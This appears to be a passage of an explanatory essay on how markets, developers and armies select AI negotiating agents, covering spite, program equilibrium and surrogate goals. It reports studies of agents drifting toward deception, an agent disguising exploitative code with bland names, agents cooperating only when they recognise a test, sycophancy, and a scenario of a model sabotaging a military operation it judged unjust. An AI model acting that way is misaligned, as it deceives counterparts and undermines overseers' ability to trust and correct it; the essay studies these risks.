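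Ability sometimes mattered more than either. An agent that knows its costs, sets its limits in advance and notices tricks can be pleasant with less risk, because it makes fewer mistakes for a counterpart to exploit. In Project Deal, a better model was worth several times as much as instructions to bargain hard seemed to be. But ability and firmness can't completely replace each other. The second version of Anthropic's shop had better models and better tools, and customers still found ways to exploit its tendency to please them.

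Few of the agents in these markets faced a determined exploiter. In Project Deal, people used agents built by the same company to trade with colleagues they would see again at the office. Anthropic says it didn't try to make the market especially competitive. The MIT ranking rewarded agents for leaving a good impression, so participants had less reason to enter ruthless agents than a firm that cares only about profit would have. An agent that does well on average against such a field may still do badly against its harshest members. *Personality engineering with AI agents* proposes pairing every combination of warmth and dominance with every other, which would show whether warm, undemanding agents lose most to cold, dominant ones.

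Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is rude. Cold agents in the competition were at a disadvantage because their counterparts could leave. A large buyer might not face that disadvantage with a supplier that depends on it.

Opponents in the MIT negotiations also had little time to learn. The encounters were one-off, so no agent could discover that a particular counterpart always gave way and then return with a higher demand. Claude's customers in the office shop could do that for months, and they told each other what worked. When their interest faded, Anthropic handed the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tried the setups from both phases and found new ways to get things for free.

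## What markets and developers select for

When Claude's shop lost money, Anthropic gave the agent better tools and carried on, because the shop was an experiment. A firm that needed the profit might have dropped the agent and copied one that earned more. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated a market where this happens automatically.

### A market that replaces bankrupt agents

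Each run had 20 agents, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lasted 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before its task. In every round, they received the same arithmetic problem, which required multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One version of the market fined an agent 500 for a wrong answer. Another had no fines but charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote.

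Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the simulation picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation of that survivor's prompt. The agents had no memory, feedback or information about what the market paid for, so they couldn't plan to do well in it.

Both markets were harsh at the start. The first agents got only 37% of the answers right, so in the market with fines they could expect to lose

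0.63 × 500 − 100 = 215

units a round. In the market that charged for tokens, they wrote 309 tokens per answer and lost 209. In either market, an agent with average results would have gone bankrupt in its fifth round.

| Market | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
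| No payments, random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The last row is a control, in which the simulation removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. Accuracy rose there too, possibly by chance or because Claude tends to add advice about careful reasoning when it rewrites a prompt. Comparing the final accuracy in each market, 94% and 10%, with the control's 67% therefore shows the effect of selection most clearly.

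Under fines, the surviving prompts included instructions to work step by step and check calculations. Under token charges, they included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, so the population had lost most of its original variety in 25 rounds.

### Traits that change together

The token market bankrupted agents that wrote out their working. Claude gets these problems right more often when it does so, and accuracy therefore collapsed, even though the market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy itself. Across all the agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, out of a maximum of 1.

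Biologists call these correlated traits. When selection acts on one of them, the other changes by roughly

change in the unpriced trait = correlation × change in the priced trait,

with both changes measured in standard deviations, a unit for how widely agents differ. If the correlation is 0.5, for example, selection that moves the priced trait by two standard deviations moves the unpriced one by about one. The rule assumes that copies closely resemble their parents and that the correlation itself doesn't change.

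Pilgrim and colleagues' result suggests that selection could make agents more or less conciliatory even if buyers pay for neither, provided that conciliation is correlated with something they do pay for. The study did not test conciliation itself, because its agents never traded or bargained with each other and so could not concede anything or exploit anyone.

Firms that look for the cheapest agent to run might end up with one that concedes early, because an agent that accepts the second offer writes fewer tokens than one that haggles for 20 turns. This should matter mostly for small purchases, where the tokens cost about as much as haggling could save. Firms will also pay for agents that keep working on a difficult software problem, and the same persistence might make an agent slower to concede in a negotiation. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly running cost or persistence correlates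 with willingness to concede.

A developer may also be able to separate correlated traits. The agents in the token market could probably have been both brief and accurate if they had had a calculator. A bargaining agent given a firm price limit in advance could likewise finish quickly without conceding much.

### Whether selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks predicts more broadly that selection will favour AI systems that are selfish towards humans. He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own kind at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He expects companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI to outcompete those that don't, and the agents with the weakest constraints to serve them best. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when it expects to get away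 with it.

Extra options are not always an advantage in bargaining. Schelling's delegate did better because the other side knew he had no authority to concede. Others may also refuse to sign a contract with an agent they know can cheat.

Hendrycks expects the usual sources of altruism to fail for advanced AI. Animals help relatives, or partners that can return the favour, but an AI far more capable than people would gain little from human favours. This is less of a problem between two AI agents of similar ability, since each can still reward or punish the other. His argument therefore gives more reason to worry about how AI will treat people than about whether conciliatory agents can survive among other agents.

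A system that is selfish in his sense could even be a soft bargainer, like the price-splitting agent that spreads because its customers never learn that they overpaid.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied that AI is so far more like livestock than wildlife, because people control which systems get copied. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models in the wild. People have bred many dogs for meekness and obedience, often by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Competition between companies need not change this as long as buyers and regulators want safety, just as flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely.

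If AI development is like animal domestication, it can produce aggressive systems as well as gentle ones. Breeders produced fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich say that an AI system bred by an army to kill would be just as domesticated as a helpful chatbot. Whether conciliatory agents survive would then depend on what the people who choose them want.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the analogy with breeding is too reassuring. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers several of their objections. The three point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. They think that with so many people selecting for different things, the process looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also shaped medieval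 crops and dogs, and that their varied tastes made it less likely that a single type would take over.

Having many kinds of agent would protect conciliatory ones less well than having many breeds protected gentle dogs. Owners can keep a lapdog away from fighting dogs, but a household's agreeable shopping agent may have to bargain with whatever agent a large retailer has chosen.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that later selection can undo what a developer selected for. A company may select for docility, and a platform that uses its model may then select for whatever keeps people's attention. Boudry accepts that this happens but says any harm still comes from human aims such as profit, rather than from blind evolution.

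Even if a developer trains an accommodating model, each firm that rents it can try several sets of instructions and keep the one that earns the most. If toughness is profitable, the firm will select for it without anyone deciding that the agent should be tough. Darwin called a similar process in farming "unconscious selection", because farmers who kept their best animals changed the breed without planning to.

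In *Evolving Deception* (2026), competition produced a trait that nobody had requested. Language-model agents competed for contracts and revised their strategies as they went. They drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could still succeed, apparently because deceptive strategies carried over better from one task to another. The agents changed themselves instead of being replaced by copies of the winners, so this was closer to learning than to selection in a population. Deception also differs from toughness, since an agent can mislead a customer about its abilities and still be a soft bargainer.

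In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong. Breeders can judge a complex AI system only by how it behaves in tests, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. A developer who wants a conciliatory agent faces the same limit, because an agent may settle every dispute in testing and still escalate in an unusual one.

### Training that rewards harming the other side

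Training selects some of an agent's behaviour before any customer sees it. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a Center on Long-Term Risk analysis by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, examines how training could produce spite. It defines a spiteful agent as one that wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. Unlike a hard bargainer, who takes a seller's money out of a desire for the money, a spiteful agent would pay to see the seller lose.

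They warn that spite can pay when a developer selects agents by relative performance. Suppose that in each match an agent can give up c points to make its opponent lose h. If the developer scores agents by their own points, doing this only lowers the agent's score. Now suppose that n agents all play each other, and the developer compares each one's total with the average of the others. An agent that harms every opponent pays c in n − 1 matches, and each of the others loses h once. Its relative score therefore changes by

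h − (n − 1)c.

With h = 3 and c = 1, a spiteful agent finishes 2 points ahead when there are two agents, even when there are four, and 16 points behind when there are 20. Press and Dyson's coercive strategies had a similar advantage in very small populations.

The size of the group gives no such protection if the developer scores each match as a win or a loss, as in a chess league, because every match is then a contest between two agents.

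Some relative scoring is harmless. A common way to train language models is to have a model answer the same question several times and reward the answers that score above the average. One answer can't lower the score of another, so this training doesn't reward spite. Relative scoring becomes risky when the task lets agents affect each other.

Macé and colleagues describe other ways that training might produce spite. Visible spite may benefit an agent in games where toughness makes the other side yield, as when two firms choose how much to produce. A model might also learn spite from people who take revenge even when they gain nothing. The remedies they suggest include scoring agents by absolute performance, rewarding them for benefiting others, and using fewer games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

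Developers still want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, which is hard to train well. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would respond to a single defection by defecting forever. If nobody defects, no agent carries out this threat, so training never penalises the threat for being too harsh.

The same gap could also make agents too soft. When its partners always cooperate, a model that forgives everything scores as well as one that retaliates, just as unconditional cooperators do as well as reciprocators when everyone else reciprocates. A developer who wants conditional conciliation therefore has to include some partners that defect, so that forgiving too much and punishing too much both lower the score.

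Macé and colleagues recognise that reducing spite could backfire, because competitors may offer worse deals to an AI they see as less spiteful. They expect this effect to be fairly small, because competitors may not know what shaped the AI's preferences or may have settled on their strategy beforehand. The first reason is weaker if competitors can buy and test the model.

### What customers notice

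Customers might favour conciliatory agents. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for being useful to them, which makes it submissive or sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) instead of dominant.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it. Users' immediate approval thus favoured agreeableness, but too much of it drew complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days.

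This episode is about how a model treats its own user. That user may want it to be tough on everyone else, as clients often want their lawyers to be. But agreeableness toward the user and agreeableness toward others may be correlated. In an ordinary chat, the only person writing to the model is the user it should please, but in a negotiation the other side writes to it too. A model that has learned to please whoever is writing might give way to both, which would fit what happened in Claude's shop.

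Sycophancy could also make an agent tougher towards others. If a seller overestimates what an old bicycle is worth, an agent that accepts the seller's estimate will turn down reasonable offers. Some agents may therefore reach too few deals because they are too agreeable to their owners.

Customers can only reward what they notice, and people in Project Deal didn't notice that the weaker model got them worse prices. Suppose that a tougher agent saves its owner 2 on an average purchase, but prices vary from one purchase to the next with a standard deviation of 20. After n purchases with each agent, the expected saving, measured in standard errors, is

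2 ÷ (20 × √(2/n)).

Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. Reaching that takes 800 purchases with each agent. After ten with each, the difference is only about 0.2 standard errors. A household might never make that many purchases, though a supermarket chain could in a few weeks.

Pressure for hard bargaining should therefore come mainly from large firms, which may make their agents bargain too hard if they judge them only by the deals they complete. Consumers will probably choose agents by their tone, speed and ability to get a deal done. If so, consumers' agents may stay soft while the agents they bargain with become tougher. Similarly, in the hawk-dove experiment with two separate populations, one population moved towards fighting and the other towards giving way. A consumer group or comparison website could change this by testing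 agents on thousands of purchases and publishing the results.

No major developer seems to have published evidence of training a general-purpose model to bargain harder or softer. Most of the recorded choices about how hard an agent bargains were made by users, such as the participants in the MIT competition who wrote instructions for ruthless or sympathetic agents. A developer whose customers include both buyers and sellers has less reason to offer tough agents, since a better price for one customer often comes at another's expense. But it might still sell tougher agents to both sides, even if the advantages cancelled out.

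### Whether competition washes out character

*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) examines the objection that competition leaves developers little control over an AI's character. Character here means stable dispositions, such as honesty or cooperativeness, that affect how an AI behaves when a choice has ethical stakes. On this view, companies will have to build whatever customers, the public and governments reward, or let customers adjust the character themselves, and users' instructions will override much of what remains. If that is right, a developer who makes a model conciliatory will have little lasting effect.

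MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures considerably narrow the choice of AI character, but they don't think the pressures determine it. They point out that companies with very different cultures succeed, and that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ noticeably. Only a handful of companies may build the most powerful systems, and AI may change too quickly for the market to remove a character that costs a company only a little profit.

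How quickly competition displaces conciliatory models depends heavily on the size of their disadvantage. Suppose a tough model and a soft one start with half the market each, and the ratio of tough to soft grows by 5% with each new generation of models. The tough model then takes about 45 generations to reach 90% of the market, which is more than 20 years if a new generation appears every six months. If the ratio grows by 50% each time, it takes only about five and a half generations, or less than three years.

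Selection can act much faster on instructions than on the underlying model. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, the descendants of one prompt usually took over within 25 rounds. A conciliatory disposition might therefore survive in the model for years while firms keep rewriting the instructions they give it. How conciliatory the agent is in a negotiation would then depend on how easily those instructions can override the disposition.

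MacAskill and Davidson also argue that some changes in character could bring large social benefits while barely reducing competitiveness. Some parts of conciliation might fit this description, such as warning before retaliating, forgiving a single late payment, or leaving a bad partner without trying to punish it. The agent's owner would lose out only when something had already gone wrong, and might gain from having fewer feuds. Ordinary concessions don't fit, because an agent that gives away an extra 5 in every deal loses its owner 5 every time.

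They think changes with little commercial downside are especially likely to exist for rare situations, since the market won't directly shape how an AI acts in, say, a constitutional crisis. One of their historical examples is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a satellite warning of an American nuclear attack in 1983, correctly judged it to be a false alarm and, against protocol, didn't report it. The most destructive conflicts are also rare, so a developer may have more freedom to make an agent restrained in a crisis than to make it generous in everyday trade.

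Correlated traits weaken this argument, however. The token market didn't directly shape accuracy either, and accuracy still collapsed. An agent that firms have selected over thousands of sales for never backing down may also refuse to back down in a crisis. A developer would have to train restraint in crises separately and check that it survives later changes to the model.

MacAskill and Davidson argue from path-dependence that early choices can shape later pressures. If the first widely used AI systems have ethical commitments, people may come to expect them and be horrified by systems that lack them. If people instead get used to AI as just a tool, companies will build AI to meet that expectation. Each generation of AI will also help develop the next.

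In the same way, early bargaining agents might establish a norm such as opening close to a fair price. But such a norm lasts only if agents don't gain by breaking it. A newcomer with extreme opening prices would profit from agents that always split the difference, but not from agents that walk away. An early start could therefore help conditionally conciliatory agents persist, but it would do little for agents that concede to everyone.

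### What armies would select for

Military demand is the hardest case for MacAskill and Davidson's view. They acknowledge that it may push companies towards AI that never refuses an order. They reply that advanced AI might make the leading country so powerful that it could freely choose the character of its military systems and still keep a decisive advantage. That argument depends on a large lead, because between closely matched rivals even a small disadvantage from restraint could be enough to rule restraint out.

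In one of their invented scenarios, an army deploys a model with an exemplary character, and the model decides that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The government then replaces it with a competitor's model that simply follows instructions. In a second version, the model has an equally good character but also follows clear rules about when it will help the military. Both political parties had a say in the rules, and the model helps with the operation.

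The government in this scenario removed a model for disobedience, not softness. A government would presumably want to decide for itself when to fight and when to concede, so it would reject an agent that attacked or gave up territory without orders. Armies may therefore select mainly for obedience and leave decisions about conceding to whoever gives the orders. An obedient agent must still be able to carry out a retreat, but the models in Payne's nuclear crises never chose to concede anything, even when they were losing.

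Which systems armies choose would also depend on how they test them. Wars are rare, but armies hold exercises often, so they can select systems for crisis behaviour that a commercial market would seldom observe. An army that scored its exercises by territory alone, as Payne's game did, would favour systems that escalate. If it also counted casualties and the risk of nuclear war, a more restrained system could score higher.

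Rival governments could also reduce the pressure on each other. MacAskill and Davidson suggest working out in advance which kinds of AI character a broad coalition of powerful parties would accept. In their example, a country six months behind in AI fears that the leading country will use AI to overthrow its government, and threatens to attack the leader's data centres. It makes no such threat in a version where both countries' AI systems follow jointly negotiated rules and each side can verify what the other's systems will and won't do.

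## Agents that can show how they will behave

The weaker country in MacAskill and Davidson's example holds back only because it can verify what the leader's AI will do. In most of the other cases so far, each side had to guess the other's disposition from its past behaviour. Claude and Gemini guessed wrongly about GPT-5.2 and lost games as a result. An AI agent's owner could offer better evidence than a track record by letting the other side read the agent's code.

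When agents can show how they will behave, two proposals let them avoid damaging conflict without becoming easier to exploit. Program equilibrium makes cooperation safe by letting programs react to each other's code. Surrogate goals redirect threats towards something harmless, so failed bargaining does less damage.

### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's code and then makes a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by replacing only their own program.

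In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that can read the other program's code can cooperate if that code is identical to its own and otherwise defect. If both owners submit this program, each gets 3. If one owner submits something else, the program defects and that owner gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable even if the two sides meet only once, whereas Tit for Tat needs a good chance of another round. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea back to 1984.

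This program would do well under selection. Among constant defectors, it earns 1 against each defector, the same as they earn against each other, but it earns 3 against any copy of itself. It also defects against unconditional cooperators, so they can't spread by drift and let defectors back in, as they can among Tit for Tat players. But programs that always defect are still in equilibrium with each other, so open code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

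Requiring an exact copy is fragile because two owners who write the same rule independently will almost never write identical code, and one different variable name is enough to make both programs defect. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tried a looser requirement. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar code, without any coordination between the two sides. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. However, the instructions also suggested falling back on Tit for Tat, which may explain much of this cooperation. A looser requirement is also easier to exploit, since a defector can copy most of a cooperator's code.

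### Proofs and simulations

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses logic instead of comparing the programs' texts. In the simplest version, a program searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If its rules of proof yield only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

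When two of these programs meet, each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, resolves this circularity. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this, so by the theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate. Both programs find that proof and cooperate, as long as the maximum proof length is large enough.

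The outcome depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) pairs the cautious program, which defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate, with a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. Since the cautious program cannot be exploited, it must be the one that defects. With the usual payoffs, it gets 5 and the trusting program gets 0. Two trusting programs defect against each other, because the circular argument that lets two cautious programs cooperate now proves defection. Agents that give each other the benefit of the doubt can therefore still fail to cooperate.

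Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations that drew on eight programs. Either all of the populations or about 96% of them ended in full cooperation, depending on the answer to an open question in logic. The cautious program usually survived alongside unconditional cooperators, because it cooperates with them. This again creates the danger that drift will let defectors in.

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that uses simulation instead of proof. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. The other program may start a simulation of its own, but the 5% chance at each step ends the chain after about 20 steps on average. When two of these programs meet, the chain ends in cooperation and each earlier step copies it, so both cooperate. A program that always defects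 gets an average payoff of 1.2 against this one, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

### When language models write the programs

Researchers wrote all of these programs by hand, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs with three objectives. They told one type of agent only to maximise its score. A cooperative type had to do this without deceiving or harming its opponent, but could defend itself. A deceptive type could mislead its opponent, including through the way it wrote its code. Opponents played ten matches, and after each one they saw each other's programs and could rewrite their own.

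They played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour.

All three types did best against cooperative agents. The other two exploited the cooperative type, but only moderately. To see which types would spread, the researchers used replicator dynamics, in which

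growth rate of a type's share = its average payoff − the population's average payoff.

In the Coin Game, agents that only maximised their score took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could become all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mixture. Cooperative agents in that game could therefore persist once they were common, but couldn't displace an established population of deceivers.

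Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative programs did better in the prisoner's dilemma because reciprocity is easy to program there, while the Coin Game also requires planning movements. If so, open code may not have protected the cooperative programs much. The programs examined each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple variants of Tit for Tat. Repeated play could have produced the same result with hidden code, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents that meet only once, the case where program equilibrium would be most useful.

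### Faked code and secret changes

A program can look more harmless than it is. In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and exploit it. The same model wrote the plan and then, in a second step, the program. The plan included instructions to give the functions bland names and never mention looking ahead. A reader who followed the calculation could still have found the prediction, because the disguise was mainly in the names.

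Some models can see through disguises of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave several models 239 programs and asked whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless string. Newer models may do better, but even a small error rate matters if someone can search for a program that a particular model will misjudge.

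Reading another agent's code perfectly doesn't help if its owner can show one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both owners can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes in which neither side randomises are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Even if only one owner can make secret changes, that owner will always defect, and the other can then do no better than defect too. A third party could prevent this by running both programs itself, if both sides trusted it.

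To predict how an agent built on a language model will behave, a counterpart would have to check the model, its instructions and any software around it. Nobody can yet predict a large model's behaviour from its internal numbers, so the counterpart would mostly have to rely on tests. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter cheating only if the agent can't distinguish them from real dealings. An agent that recognises a test can cooperate during it and defect elsewhere.

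Partial information about another program can be enough for cooperation, at least in these simulations. The simulations varied how much of the uncertainty about the other program a signal removed, and how confident a program had to be before it cooperated. When 50% confidence was enough, full cooperation became possible once a signal about behaviour removed 14% of the uncertainty. At 80% confidence, the signal had to remove 48%, and programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. Below these thresholds, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection. These figures come from a list of only eight known programs, so we can't use them to estimate how much testing a real agent would need.

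### When one side can see more

Transparency may also expose what an agent needs to hide. If the code of the buyer's agent in the first section shows that the machine is worth 100 to its principal, a seller's agent that can read the code will ask for 99. Clifton suggests that the two sides could let copies of their agents inspect each other and report only what the two sides need to reach a deal. The buyer's agent could then show that it will keep an agreement without revealing the most it would pay.

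An agent that can read the other's code may also be at a disadvantage if it simply chooses the best reply to that code. The other agent's owner can then submit a program that always fights and take the whole prize, as with visible toughness in the hawk-dove game. A conciliatory agent needs to check whether the other program's behaviour depends on its own, and to avoid rewarding programs whose owners deliberately made them inflexible.

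Clifton adds that better ways of making commitments could encourage some agents to commit to threats. Two agents can also commit to incompatible demands before either sees the other's commitment. Surrogate goals are meant to limit the damage in such cases.

### Redirecting a threat

Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a competitor who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob, a businessman, leaves the market. Bob tells his agent to treat the competitor burning $100 of its own money as just as bad as the advertising. The competitor can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the competitor carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

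Suppose someone demands 4 from an agent's owner and threatens to do 10 worth of harm. The agent gives in 70% of the time, and the threatener carries out the threat whenever it refuses. The owner's average loss is

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8.

If the threat targets a harmless token and the agent behaves as before, the owner loses only 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The threatener collects 2.8 on average in both cases. If the threatener loses 2 by carrying out either threat, its average gain falls to 2.8 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2.

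| The agent's policy | Owner's average loss | Threatener's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to 70% of real threats | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Gives in to every real threat | 4 | 4 |
| Gives in to 70% of threats against the token | 2.8 | 2.2 |

An agent that always gave in would also reduce the loss from each threat, but it would nearly double the threatener's gain. If the number of threats then rose by more than 45%, the owner would lose more than under the original policy. A surrogate goal gives nobody a new reason to make threats, because it doesn't make them more profitable.

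This requires the two threats to take the same money and effort and carry the same risks for the threatener. A threatener might be sued for spreading false rumours about a restaurant, but might not be sued for threatening to burn their own money. A surrogate that is easier or less risky to threaten would attract more threats. In the example, the owner would still be better off unless the number of threats more than doubled.

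### Training an agent to treat two threats alike

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios and older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In each scenario, a model faced either an ordinary threat or an equally costly threat to burn money. Without special instructions, even strong models were often just as likely to give in to a threat to burn money as to an ordinary one. The researchers had to tell the models not to give in to threats to burn money before they could test the surrogate goal.

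Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. A model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in, and a threatener would then go back to real threats. A three-step method worked much better. In response to separate prompts, the model first checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat and then rewrote that threat as an ordinary one. Finally, it answered the rewritten version in a new conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. Additional training, tried only on GPT-3.5, matched the intended behaviour slightly better than the three-step method, but it had more effect on how the model reacted to burning money when nobody was making a threat.

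The experiment shows that models can treat two threats alike, but it measured only the target's replies and didn't test whether a threatener would accept the substitute. The scenarios also only let the target give in or refuse. In a real dispute, Bob's agent might answer negative advertising with advertising of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be.

### Threateners who prefer real harm

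If an agent reacts to both threats the same way, the threatener has no reason to choose the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent could give in slightly less often to real threats. If it gave in to 65% of them, the threatener's average gain from a real threat would fall from 2.2 to 1.9, so the threatener would do better to threaten the token. But if a threatener ignored the token and made a real threat anyway, the owner's average loss would rise from 5.8 to 6.1.

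A spiteful threatener is harder to redirect. Suppose it values doing the real harm at 3. It then gains 3.1 on average from a real threat, and prefers the token only if the agent gives in to less than 40% of real threats. Other threateners may want real harm for practical reasons. A competitor may gain customers when Bob's reputation suffers, and an extortionist may want to frighten its next victim. Surrogate goals are therefore most useful against a threatener who wants only a concession.

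The owner also has a reason to cheat. Once the threatener has switched to threatening the token, the owner would do best to secretly tell the agent to stop caring about it. The agent could then refuse every demand without losing anything it cares about. A threatener who suspects this will go back to real threats, so surrogate goals depend on the same verification as program equilibrium. The threatener would need to see that the agent will sometimes give in to protect the token, and that the owner can't overrule it.

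### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals into the safe Pareto improvements mentioned in the first section, which leave every party at least as well off however they would have played the original game. Most other agreements require the parties to predict how the original game would go. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing whether two people should play Chicken or receive $5 each. In Chicken each player can dare or swerve, and if both dare they crash. Each player may expect the other to swerve, so both may think they would lose by taking the $5, even if an outsider would consider the offer fair.

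*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gets around this with a "token game". The players first commit to what they will really do for each combination of tokens, then choose between tokens labelled "dare" and "swerve". In one example, the payoffs change as follows.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
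| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

The higher payoffs are possible because the second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never do this without a binding agreement, but with one it can concede and receive 3 from the first player in return, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both choose the "dare" token, a lottery decides the outcome: they crash only five times in 12, and otherwise both swerve.

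Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so daring is worthwhile at the same odds as before. In the original game, a player who dares gets 2 more than by swerving if the other swerves, and 10 less if the other dares. In the token game, these differences are 1 and 5. If the agreement had only made crashes less harmful, daring would have become more attractive, just as milder injuries increase the share of hawks.

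The argument assumes that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. People and language models may not. In Keiffer and Deutsch's experiments, the same payoffs led to different behaviour when the researchers described them differently. If players dared more often because the new game seemed safer, the improvement would no longer be guaranteed.

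When no better outcome is available inside the game, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest involving an outsider. In ordinary Chicken, two players who both choose the "dare" token could avoid the crash and instead pay the outsider 24 points in total, leaving each with −9, the same as if they had crashed. They sell the right to this payment in advance and split the proceeds. If each player dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the right is worth up to 24/36, or two-thirds of a point. The players still have the same reason to avoid both daring, but the points they lose go to the outsider instead of being destroyed. The outsider must have no influence on the players, because it profits when both dare.

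### Agreeing on the arrangement

A game often has several safe improvements, and the parties may disagree about which to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested random games and found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common. Payments also tended to make this disagreement harder to resolve, because they can shift gains from one party to the other. Arrangements that change only what the agents try to achieve, as surrogate goals do, tended to cause less disagreement.

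The parties could also agree on what happens if their demands clash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs use "renegotiation", which replaces a failed outcome with one that both sides prefer. In the earlier deadlock, the buyer's agent won't pay more than 65 and the seller's won't accept less than 95. If their programs settled on 80 whenever they clashed, both owners would gain this time. But each owner would have less to lose from an extreme demand, so the fallback could make such demands more common.

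A conciliatory agent risks less by conceding on which safe improvement to adopt than by conceding on the dispute itself. If it accepts the one its counterpart prefers, it may get only a small share of the benefit, but it should end up no worse off than in the original game. It loses this protection if the counterpart can change its program after the agreement, or if the two sides would have played the original game differently.
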